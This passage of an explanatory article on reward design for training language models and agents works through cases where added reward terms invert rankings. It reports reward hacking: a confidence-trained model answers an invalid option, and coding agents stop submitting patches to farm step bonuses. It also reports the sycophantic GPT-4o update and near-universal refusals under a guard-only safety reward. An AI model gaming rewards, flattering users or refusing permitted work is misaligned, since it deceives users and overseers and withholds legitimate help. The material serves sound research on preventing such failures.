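More points for correctness would not fully repair the logarithmic version. With 2 points for a correct answer, the fifty-fifty attempt averages 0.31, but an attempt with a 10% chance still averages −0.13. Damani and colleagues prove that this problem has no end. If λ is the number of points for a correct answer and S(q, c) is the amount the scoring rule takes away, better answers earn at least as much as worse ones only if

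S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q.

The left side is how much more the scoring rule deducts for being right than for being wrong at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so 1 point for correctness is enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − q) / q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed λ is large enough for every q. Similarly, no fixed penalty is large enough for a reward model whose scores have no upper limit.

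The researchers then trained models to test whether the inversion would occur. In a small prediction game, the model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1, an invalid option, with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. After training with the logarithmic score, the model answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, but its calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, was perfect. The model trained with the Brier score kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time.

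The same failure did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. There the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version and 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The game was also designed to keep the model uncertain, and its prompt explicitly described the high-scoring wrong answer, which probably made that answer much easier to find.

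They did see a collapse on HotpotQA when they removed the correctness points. Starting from the model with 63.0% accuracy, they trained on the Brier term alone, under which an answer that is sure to be wrong earns the maximum reward if the model states a confidence of 0. Accuracy fell to 0 as the model began giving empty or trivial answers. In another run, they applied the same reward only to the part of the output where the model analysed and stated its confidence, not to the answer, and accuracy held at 62.0%.

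Combining the correctness and Brier terms worked as the researchers intended. On HotpotQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training on the combined reward, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Bonuses for short answers

A length term can cause the same kind of inversion. Models that reason at length are expensive to run, so designers reward brevity, but the shortest answer to a hard problem is usually wrong. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes a length penalty that treats right and wrong answers differently.

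The rule compares several answers that the model has written to the same problem. For each one it computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length),

so the shortest answer gets 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the previous case.) A correct answer receives λ as it stands. A wrong answer receives λ only if it is negative, and 0 otherwise. The result is then multiplied by a weight and added to the main reward.

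In this example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the length term has an illustrative weight of 1.5. The table compares the Kimi rule with a plain rule that gives every answer its λ, correct or not.

| Answer | Total under the plain rule | Total under the Kimi rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest, correct | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Longest, correct | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shortest, wrong | 0.75 | 0 |
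| Longest, wrong | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Under the plain rule, a short wrong answer scores half a point more than a long correct one. The Kimi rule removes the bonus for short wrong answers. It can keep the penalty for long wrong answers because lowering a wrong answer's score can never put it above a correct one.

The weight still matters because a long correct answer can lose points. The plain rule keeps correct answers above incorrect ones only if the weight is below 1, while the Kimi rule allows a weight of up to 2. These limits are derived from the formula, not from a failure observed in training.

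The rule also leaves some pressure towards short wrong answers. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the longest ones lose points and the shorter half score 0. Training will then favour the shorter ones, even though the problem may need longer reasoning.

### Software agents that stop submitting their work

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a language model to fix faults in software. The model works in steps, reading files, running commands and editing code, and finally submits a *patch*, the set of changes it proposes. The main reward depends on how the episode ends:

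| End of the episode | Main reward |
|---|---|
| No patch submitted | −2 |
| Empty patch submitted | −1 |
| Patch submitted, but it fails the tests | 0 |
| Patch passes the tests | 10 |

Each correctly formatted step adds 0.1, and the model receives a further reward for how it calls its tools. The violation here is failing to finish the job.

If the format bonus is the only bonus counted, an agent that takes 40 well-formatted steps and never submits anything gets −2 + 4 = 2 points, while an agent that takes 10 such steps and submits a patch that fails the tests gets 1 point. (The step counts are invented.) An agent that never submits scores higher than one that submits a failing patch if it takes more than 20 additional well-formatted steps.

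A working patch would still score higher than both, but the model almost never produced one. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 0.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real software faults. Because the model so rarely earned the 10-point reward, what it learned depended on how the reward ranked the failures.

When the rewards were added together, the share of tasks in which the model submitted its work fell from 47.6% to 19.4% after 25 training steps and to 1.4% after 100, by which point it solved no tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the model collecting step rewards instead of completing the task.

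Their repair cancels the step rewards when the main reward is too low, so an agent that never submits gets −2 however many tidy steps it takes. With this change and the same starting model, the submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps, then fell to 80.6% after 100, averaged over three runs. The contrast is large enough that the way the rewards were added probably caused the collapse.

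The paper is slightly inconsistent about when the bonuses are cancelled. Its formula cancels them when the main reward is 0 or less, which includes patches that fail the tests, but its written description cancels them only for missing and empty patches. Both versions rank a failed patch above no patch.

The agents did not get better at programming. They solved 0.2% of the problems throughout, and at the 75-step peak they had changed code in only 22.4% of tasks. Most submissions therefore seem to have been empty patches, which score −1 instead of −2. The repaired reward put the outcomes in the right order, and the model learned the easiest way to raise its score.

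Rewards for progress can go wrong in a similar way even when the agent breaks no rule. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that travels in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long visual tasks, compares rewarding the total progress so far at every step with rewarding only the change since the last step.

If the reward at each step is the fraction of the task completed so far, an agent that gets halfway and stays there for ten steps earns 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. An agent that finishes the task in four equal steps earns only 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5. Rewarding only the change in progress gives them 0.5 and 1, so the agent that finishes earns more.

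The cumulative reward made training modestly less effective but caused nothing like the collapse that Sun and colleagues saw. On the strict measure of the Process500 test, the version that rewarded change scored 25.8% and the cumulative version scored 22.6%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6).

### User feedback and the sycophantic GPT-4o

The best-known case of an added reward causing trouble is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. This case also has the fewest published details. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

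OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives 0.8 to a frank answer and 0.3 to a flattering one, while the ratings signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The frank answer leads by 0.5 on the main reward alone, but the flattering answer wins by 1.2 to 1.1 when both signals are added at equal weight. This can happen even if both signals work properly, since users may have liked the flattering answer more.

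OpenAI did not publish the formula, the weights or the scores of any pair of answers, so nobody outside the company can check whether flattering answers received a higher combined reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the flattery. Without a comparison of training runs with and without the ratings signal, any estimate of how much that signal contributed is an informed guess.

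OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release tests and released the model. As an immediate fix, it restored the earlier version. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

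## How large a penalty must be in tasks of many steps

For a single answer, a penalty only has to exceed the bonus range, but an agent that takes many steps can collect the bonuses again at every step. With the bonuses from the earlier chatbot example, two steps that each earn the full 1.5 points would outweigh the penalty of 1.6.

Discounting limits the total reward an agent can collect, but it also shrinks penalties that arrive late. With γ = 0.99 and at most 1 point a step, even an endless episode is worth no more than 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 points. A penalty that arrives after 500 steps counts for about 0.7% of its original size.

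Suppose an agent earns 1 point at each of n steps and then commits a violation that ends the episode. A safe but useless agent earns nothing. The violating episode scores lower than the useless one only if

γⁿP > 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, which is the same as P > (1/γⁿ − 1) / (1 − γ).

| Steps before the violation | Penalty needed without discounting | Penalty needed with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.6 |
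| 100 | 100 | 173 |
| 500 | 500 | 15,120 |

With discounting, a penalty of 10,000 points is too small for a violation after 500 steps, even when the reward is only 1 point a step.

### Leaving early to save the cost of staying

Designers often subtract a small amount of reward at every step so that the agent works quickly. If a violation ends the episode, it also ends those deductions. Suppose a robot loses 1 point a step, needs 50 more steps to finish its job, and loses 20 points if it falls over, which ends the episode. It loses 50 points if it finishes the job but only about 20 if it falls over at once, so falling gives it the higher total reward.

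Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has an example of this on a grid four squares wide and three high. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The top-right square is an exit worth 1 point, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. One square in the middle is blocked. Every move carries the same penalty, c. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time.

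The choice is simplest in the square to the left of the bad exit, where the bad exit is one move away and the good exit is two. If moves never slipped and each lost c points, the bad exit would earn −1 − c and the good exit 1 − 2c, so the bad exit would score higher once c passed 2. Slips sometimes carry the agent into the exit it was avoiding, which narrows the average difference in exit reward between the two plans from 2 points to about 1.5. Solving the equations for the whole grid shows that when each move loses more than about 1.65 points, the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one.

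The bad exit is worth −1 throughout, and only the cost c of avoiding it changes. If moves never slip, taking a bad exit worth −P from this square scores lower than taking the good one as long as P > c − 1. A designer who raises the cost per move to get faster behaviour may therefore have to raise the penalty as well. A designer can also make the opposite mistake of rewarding each move slightly, in which case the best policy stays away from both exits for as long as it can.

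### Shaping terms that cancel along the path

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop, because riding towards the goal earned points and riding away from it did not lose any. If the reward were 1 point per metre, a lap that went 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back would earn 10 points. Without discounting, the total grows with each lap, so in an episode of unlimited length it eventually exceeds any fixed penalty.

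Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known faults of this kind to the form of the shaping term, and they gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, with Φ₀ for the potential at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the potentials after each step, the discounted total is

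(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way over any number of steps. If the designer gives every final state a potential of 0, every episode that starts in the same state receives −Φ₀ from shaping, whichever route the agent takes. Adding the same constant to two episodes cannot change their order, so shaping of this form adds nothing to the bonus range. Without discounting, the circling bicycle would lose 10 points on the way back for every 10 it gained.

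The condition on final states is easy to overlook, and it matters most for violations that end the episode. The invented driving reward from the previous section gave 100 points for each kilometre. That is a difference in potential, with Φ equal to 100 times the kilometres driven, but the car that crashed halfway through a 2 km trip kept its 100 points. If the designer had set the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, the car would have lost those points when it crashed.

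Arriving would then subtract 200 points, so the main reward would have to reward arrival directly. If it gives 200 points for arriving, the completed trip scores 200, the parked car 0 and the crash −C. Any positive C then puts a car that is sure to crash below the parked car, whereas the original reward needed a penalty of more than 100 points. Putting a car that only sometimes crashes below the parked car would still require a much larger penalty.

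*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any added reward of another form may make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the return from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates come from the potential. The shaping is, in effect, an initial estimate of which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

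Many engineers do without this guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a simulated humanoid robot, notes that most successful robotics work has relied on simpler shaping terms that can change the best policy. Useful advice can be hard to express as a potential, and a designer who adds a bonus for smooth movement may want the bonus to affect the final behaviour.

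When a chatbot gives only one answer, a potential-based term doesn't change how the possible answers to a prompt rank by reward, so it can neither cause an inversion nor repair one. The episode begins at the prompt and ends after the answer, so with a potential of 0 at the end, the term adds the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to the reward for every answer to that prompt.

### How long a violation can take to arrive

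The table at the start of this section suggests that the penalty must grow with the length of the episode. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a bound that depends instead on a smaller number of steps, H. They call a state *irrecoverable* if a violation will follow whatever the agent does, and they assume that it follows within H steps. For example, a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian is in an irrecoverable state, even though it has not hit anyone yet. For the car, H is roughly the time it takes to brake to a halt.

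In their reward, an agent that commits a violation stays in the violating state for good and loses C points at every later step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can therefore earn at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which comes to

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid violations forever, so it is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second, and rearranging, gives

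C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.73 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. The agent receives this penalty at every step after the violation, so the total, discounted to the moment of the violation, is C / (1 − γ), or 100 times C. These totals match the penalties in the table. A designer who treated C as a one-time penalty would set it a hundred times too low.

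Penalizing the agent at every step after a violation, forever, also removes the incentive to end a task early by committing one. Suppose the agent can lose up to 1 point on an ordinary step and never earns any, so that r_min is −1 and r_max is 0. The bound then becomes C > 1/γ^H, which is always more than 1. The agent therefore loses more on each step after a violation than on any step before it, so it can't reduce its losses by ending its work early.

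H counts steps from the current decision, not from the start of the episode. Suppose a driver has collected 1 point a step for 500 steps and now has to brake. It keeps those 500 points whether or not it brakes, so only the rewards from this moment on affect which choice is better. If a collision would follow within 10 steps, a C just above 0.11 is enough to make braking the better choice.

The bound guarantees that the best policy is safe, but it is weaker than separation because it doesn't put every violating episode below every safe one. With the same C, an episode of 500 good steps followed by a violation has a discounted return of about 99, while a safe episode in which the agent earns nothing has a return of 0. The best policy is still safe because it would collect the same 500 points and then brake.

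The proof assumes that the designer can say which states count as violations, though the designer need not know which states are irrecoverable. It also assumes that rewards have known limits, that H exists, and that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When the agent relies on a learned model of the environment, a further theorem guarantees a safe choice only if the model's range of predictions always includes the true next state and some action looks good enough even under the worst prediction.

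An appendix sketches an extension to environments with random outcomes, but two of its conditions contradict each other. An action counts as irrecoverable if even the most careful later behaviour leaves at least a probability p of a violation, and q is the least probability that such an action causes a violation within H steps. The penalty formula divides by qγ^H − p, which must be positive for the formula to work. But according to the appendix, q cannot exceed p, so qγ^H is smaller than p. With rewards from 0 to 1, no penalty then satisfies the inequality.

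The sketch could still work where actions are either almost harmless or almost certain to end badly, because q could then be well above p. Thomas and colleagues left experiments involving chance for later work.

Their experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The robots earned the task reward for moving forward. The researchers removed the bonus that three of these tasks normally give for every step the robot stays upright, because it would have rewarded safety indirectly. Their algorithm trained several networks to predict the robot's next state, used them to simulate 10 steps ahead, and computed C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.

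Averaged over five runs, the method earned at least as much reward as four other safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. Those four methods learned without a predictive model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. A better comparison is with the same algorithm with C set to 0, which learned about as quickly but committed more violations.

When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values gave substantially fewer violations but slower progress in the task. The count covers all of training, including the random behaviour at the start, so some violations are compatible with a proof about the best policy. The algorithm was also less cautious than the proof, which uses the worst predicted outcome of each action. The researchers found that averaging the predictions worked better, probably because using the worst case discouraged exploration.

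### The smallest penalty that works

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (*ROSARL*, 2023) looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the task rewards are. They allow for random outcomes, do not discount rewards, and consider only violations that end the episode. They define a policy as safe if it minimizes the probability of a violation from every state, so a safe policy may still commit violations where some risk is unavoidable.

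The paper's first example is a chain of four states. From the start, one route reaches the goal in two steps by way of a waypoint, and the other reaches an unsafe state in one step. Every step normally gives a reward of −1, so the route to the goal earns −2. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, going there is the best policy, which is the same problem as the early exit in the grid. The longer route becomes the best policy only when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

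Two properties of the environment determine their penalty. The *diameter*, D, is the longest average time that any policy takes to end the episode, measured from whichever state makes it longest. *Controllability* describes how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. The paper writes it as C, but K avoids confusion with the penalty of Thomas and colleagues. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for a violation, called the *Minmax penalty*, is the smaller of R_min and

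(R_min − R_max) × D / K.

An unsafe policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward over a safer one. The penalty must cancel that gain, but it counts only in proportion to how much the safer policy lowers the probability of a violation. If that reduction is 0.1, only a tenth of the penalty counts, so the penalty must be ten times the gain. In the deterministic chain, R_min is −1, R_max is 0, D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives the correct penalty of −2.

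*ROSARL* states that this value is exact. Any lower reward for violations makes the best policy safe, and any higher one makes it unsafe.

Calculating D and K would mean examining every policy, so the researchers use an estimate. The agent tracks the highest and lowest returns it has estimated for any state, and the reward for a violation is the lowest estimate minus the highest. This amounts to assuming K = 1. In a random environment, accidents reduce the agent's lowest estimate, so the penalty grows.

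In principle, the penalty can grow too large. From an irrecoverable state, the estimated return approaches the penalty. The rule then subtracts the highest estimate from that return, which makes the penalty larger, and the next visit can repeat the process. If the highest estimate is positive, nothing in the update limits this growth as long as the agent keeps reaching such states.

### What large penalties cost in learning time

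Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties of different sizes in a small grid containing a goal and a square of lava. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 at each step, and a quarter of its moves were random. They set the reward for the lava to values between 0 and −5, trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, and averaged the results over 70 runs. Policies trained with small penalties often ended in the lava, while large penalties produced safer policies that took longer to converge. The penalty the agent estimated itself gave a good balance between safety and speed of convergence.

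They also varied the share of random moves from zero to half. As that share rose, the estimated penalty grew and the agent learned longer routes that stayed further from the lava. Failures still became more common, because the agent started next to the lava and a random move could push it in.

A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with any collision ending the episode. The researchers added the estimated penalty to TRPO, an established training method, and compared the result with ordinary TRPO and with two methods that explicitly limit collisions, with the limit set to zero. On average over 10 runs, the three comparison methods earned high returns in short episodes that often ended in a collision. The version with the estimated penalty collided far less often and still learned the task, but its returns were lower. In a simpler setting with one large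 obstacle, adding random moves had little effect on collisions or returns.

These results support the estimate as a practical method for environments like the ones tested. The resulting policies were very cautious, which *ROSARL* lists as a limitation, along with the method's restriction to violations that end the episode. A designer who would accept a slightly higher risk for a much shorter route cannot specify that trade-off directly. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel make a similar criticism about planning problems with dead ends, where tuning a penalty for failure gives the operator only implicit control over the balance between safety and efficiency.

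### Two policies that are equally safe

Controllability, K, depends on how much policies differ in safety. For any two different policies, there is a state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If even one pair is equally safe from every state, K is 0. The formula then divides by zero, and the theorem does not apply because it covers only environments with K above 0. The experiments do not reveal this problem because the algorithm never calculates K.

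Pairs of equally safe policies are common. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with no danger on either side, has two such policies. The four-state chain also has such pairs, because both actions have the same effect at the waypoint, so two policies that differ only there are equally safe. *ROSARL* gets K = 1 for the chain by counting only two "relevant" policies, one for each action, but its formal definition does not exclude the others.

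A natural fix is to ignore pairs of policies that are equally safe. With a finite number of policies, K is then always above 0, and the argument that a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe seems to hold, at least when R_min is not positive and R_max is not negative. But the penalty may be impractically large. If two policies differ in risk by one in a million, K is at most a millionth, and the formula multiplies the penalty by at least a million.

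Even with the repair, the claim that the penalty is the smallest one possible is still false. The chain is a counterexample when its moves are partly random. Suppose the first move has the effect of the other action 25% of the time, and each attempt to leave the waypoint fails 25% of the time. The action aimed at the waypoint then ends in the unsafe state 25% of the time, and the other action 75% of the time. D is still 2 and K is 0.5, so the formula gives −4.

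Now suppose the reward for the unsafe state is −3. The route through the waypoint loses 7/3 points on average: 1 for the first step and 4/3 for getting from the waypoint to the goal.

| First action | Calculation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the waypoint | 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × (−7/3) | −2.50 |
| Aimed at the unsafe state | 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × (−7/3) | −2.83 |

The safer action scores higher, although −3 is above −4 and the best policy should be unsafe according to the theorem. The best policy actually switches at −7/3 (about −2.33), where the unsafe state reduces the total reward as much as the average trip through the waypoint does. In this example the formula gives a penalty that is sufficient but larger than necessary, and the lava grid experiments show that an unnecessarily large penalty has drawbacks.

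A workshop version, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), withdraws the claim of an exact formula and uses diameter and controllability to give only a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. The workshop poster adds that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. The poster gives no new formula for controllability, so it does not settle what happens when two policies are equally safe.

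The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents the estimate as the main contribution. Its abstract describes the penalty as the gap between the highest and lowest estimated state values, and reports that agents learned safe policies with it. The abstract doesn't mention diameter or controllability.

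## Score floors for safe outputs and ceilings for unsafe ones

A penalty is sure to work only if the designer knows how much the other terms can add up to, and a reward model's score may have no limit. The designer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which scores each kind of output can receive. The *floor*, f, is the lowest score a safe output can receive, and the *ceiling*, c, is the highest score an unsafe output can receive. The designer sets c below f.

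To build such a reward, the designer first squashes the total of all the bonuses, B, into a number u between 0 and 1. The preference formula from the first section does this for any total, with u = 1 / (1 + e^−B). A safe output then scores f + u, and an unsafe output scores c − v, where v is any number from 0 to 1. Two lines prove separation:

score of any safe output = f + u ≥ f

score of any unsafe output = c − v ≤ c < f.

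The proof's only assumption about the bonuses is that u cannot be negative. Adding a style bonus before the squashing can change which safe answer scores highest, but it can't raise a violation's score above the ceiling.

When the bonuses have known limits, a large enough penalty creates both a floor for safe answers and a ceiling for unsafe ones. In the running chatbot example, the bonuses total between 0 and 1.5, so a penalty of 1.6 puts the floor at 0 and the ceiling at −0.1. Suppose instead that the helpfulness term is a reward model's raw score, with the totals shown in the next table. The "ceiling only" column lowers any unsafe total above −1 to −1 and leaves safe totals unchanged. The last column squashes the safe totals, with f = 0, and gives every violation −0.5.

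| Answer | Total of bonuses | Penalty of 5 | Ceiling only | Floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Polished unsafe answer | 6 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Curt refusal | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Sloppy unsafe answer | 2 | −3 | −1 | −0.5 |

With the penalty, the polished unsafe answer outscores the refusal. With only a ceiling, both unsafe answers outscore it, because the refusal scores below −1. A ceiling therefore can't guarantee that unsafe answers score below safe ones unless something also keeps the safe answers' scores above the ceiling.

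The guarantee also fails if the designer adds a term after setting the floor and ceiling. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains agents that search for information before they answer. On its safety prompts, every unsafe answer gets the same negative score and every safe answer gets its helpfulness score. The reward then adds points for each safe search query and subtracts points for each unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1, the worst safe answer scores 0 and each safe query adds 0.1. An agent that makes 11 safe queries and gives an unsafe answer scores 0.1, more than an agent that gives the worst safe answer without searching. A limit on the total reward for queries would prevent this.

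Penalties for other faults can push a safe output's score below that of an unsafe one. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), a model commits to a plan for handling a request before it answers. When the plan is wrong, the base reward gives −0.5 to a safe answer but 0 to an unsafe one. The full reward adds more terms, including one for safety, so whether the safe answer ends up scoring higher depends on their weights.

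### The Qwen3Guard hybrid reward

Qwen3Guard is a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team that label text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of using one of them to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on harmful prompts. The "guard-only" reward gives 1 point if the classifier labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The "hybrid" reward adds a helpfulness score from WorldPM, a preference model that the Qwen team introduced in *WorldPM* (2025):

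| Output | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or answer | −10 or the WorldPM score, whichever is lower |
| Refusal | −5 or the WorldPM score, whichever is lower |
| Anything else | The WorldPM score |

An unsafe answer with a WorldPM score of 4 gets a reward of −10. A refusal with a score of 1 gets −5, and a safe, useful answer with a score of 4 gets 4. Refusals get at most −5 even when the request is harmful, so the model usually earns the most reward by giving a safe, useful answer.

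The formula doesn't guarantee that safe answers score above −10. A safe answer with a WorldPM score of −12 keeps that score and ranks below an unsafe answer that WorldPM scores highly. The order is correct if WorldPM's scores never go below −10 in practice. But learned scores have no natural zero, so the same formula with a different preference model could rank answers differently. A designer could ensure the correct order by giving every safe refusal exactly −5 and every other safe answer at least −4.

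The report gives these results for the model without its step-by-step "thinking" mode. Two separate models judged safety, and Arena-Hard-v2 measures the general quality of answers:

| Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusal rate | Arena-Hard-v2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
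| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The guard-only reward separates safe outputs from unsafe ones perfectly when the classifier's labels are correct. But it also gives a refusal the same 1 point as the best safe answer, and the trained model refused almost everything. The hybrid reward made the model much safer without causing such widespread refusals. Results in thinking mode were similar, although the hybrid version's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

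After hybrid training, one judge rates 13.5% of answers unsafe and the other rates 1.9% unsafe. The missing floor is a possible but unproven cause, and controversial answers are another possible cause. The guard-only reward counts controversial answers as violations, but the hybrid formula refers only to unsafe ones. If the −10 limit doesn't apply to controversial answers, they keep their full helpfulness score.

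### Four cases in a fixed order

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, train reasoning models to write a short safety check between their reasoning and their final answer when a request looks risky. They score each response according to whether the answer is safe and whether the check is present:

| Case | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safe answer, with a check | w_a, plus up to 2 points for the quality of the safety reasoning |
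| B | Safe answer, no check | w_b |
| C | Unsafe answer, with a check | w_c |
| D | Unsafe answer, no check | 0 |

The design is meant to score A above B, B above C and C above D, and it requires w_a > w_b > w_c. Quality points cannot invert this order because only responses in case A receive them.

The floor for safe answers is w_b, and the ceiling for unsafe answers is w_c or 0, whichever is higher. To keep every safe answer above every unsafe one, w_b must exceed both w_c and 0, but the published inequalities require only that it exceed w_c. With weights of 1, −1 and −2, for example, all the inequalities hold, yet an unsafe answer with no check scores 0 and a safe answer with no check scores −1. Requiring w_c to be positive fixes the whole order. The researchers probably assume this, since they describe case D as completely unacceptable, but readers can't confirm it because the weights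 aren't published.

Miao and colleagues use the scores to choose examples for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model writes four responses to each of 20,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt form a training pair if their scores differ by at least a threshold, δ. DPO uses only the order within a pair, so the weights matter only for choosing the pairs.

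When all four responses are unsafe and w_c is at least δ, an unsafe answer with a check can become the preferred example. Requiring the preferred response to be safe would prevent this.

The models became safer in two stages, first through supervised training on examples of the check and then through DPO. These are averages over four models:

| Stage | Unsafe on direct harmful requests | Unsafe on jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
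|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 16.2% | 27.2% | 3.5% |
| After supervised training | 5.7% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| After DPO | 3.6% | 7.8% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came before the four-case reward was used. The benefit of DPO also varied by model. On the WildJailbreak test, it cut the unsafe rate of a 70-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 1.5%, but Qwen3-32B's rate stayed at about 27%. The researchers did not try a different scoring rule with the same pipeline, so it's unclear how much the ranking contributed.

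### What squashing does to safe answers

Squashing preserves the order of safe answers but changes the gaps between them. Under the preference formula, raising the total from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the score, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a gap of 0.04 multiplies the better answer's odds by about 1.5, whereas a raw gap of 2 would multiply them by almost 500 million. Training on squashed scores therefore does little to improve answers that are already good.

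That loss may be acceptable, given how much better squashed scores worked for Fu and colleagues. Cutting scores off at the floor loses more, because if every safe total below 0 becomes 0, a clumsy refusal gets the same score as a much worse one.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, test how much room to leave for such differences. Their method, HERO, trains models on mathematics, so the violation here is a wrong answer. A checking program decides whether each answer is right, and a reward model grades the answers within each group. Wrong answers to a problem score from −α to α and right ones from 1 − β to 1 + β. The ceiling is α and the floor is 1 − β, so separation requires

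α + β < 1.

The paper allows α and β to be as large as 1, which is large enough to break the condition. If both are 0.6, for example, the best wrong answer scores 0.6 and the worst right answer scores 0.4. The paper discusses values of α from 0.05 to 0.2, which satisfy the condition for any β below 0.8.

HERO's ranges extend in both directions from 0 and 1, so they meet if they grow too wide. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains models to judge other models' answers, avoids this by scoring incorrect judgments 0 and correct ones between 1 and 1 + λ. Raising λ leaves more room to distinguish among correct judgments without bringing their scores any closer to 0.

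In HERO, the best width depended on how easily a program could check the answers. When checking was easy, α = 0.05 worked best. On a mixture that included answers the checker often failed to recognise, 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, but ranges wider than that slightly reduced performance.

Tao and colleagues trained a small model on easily checked problems with each type of reward. On tests with easily checked answers, HERO averaged 62.0%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. On tests with hard-to-check answers, HERO scored 66.3%, the checker alone 57.1%, and the reward model alone 54.6%.

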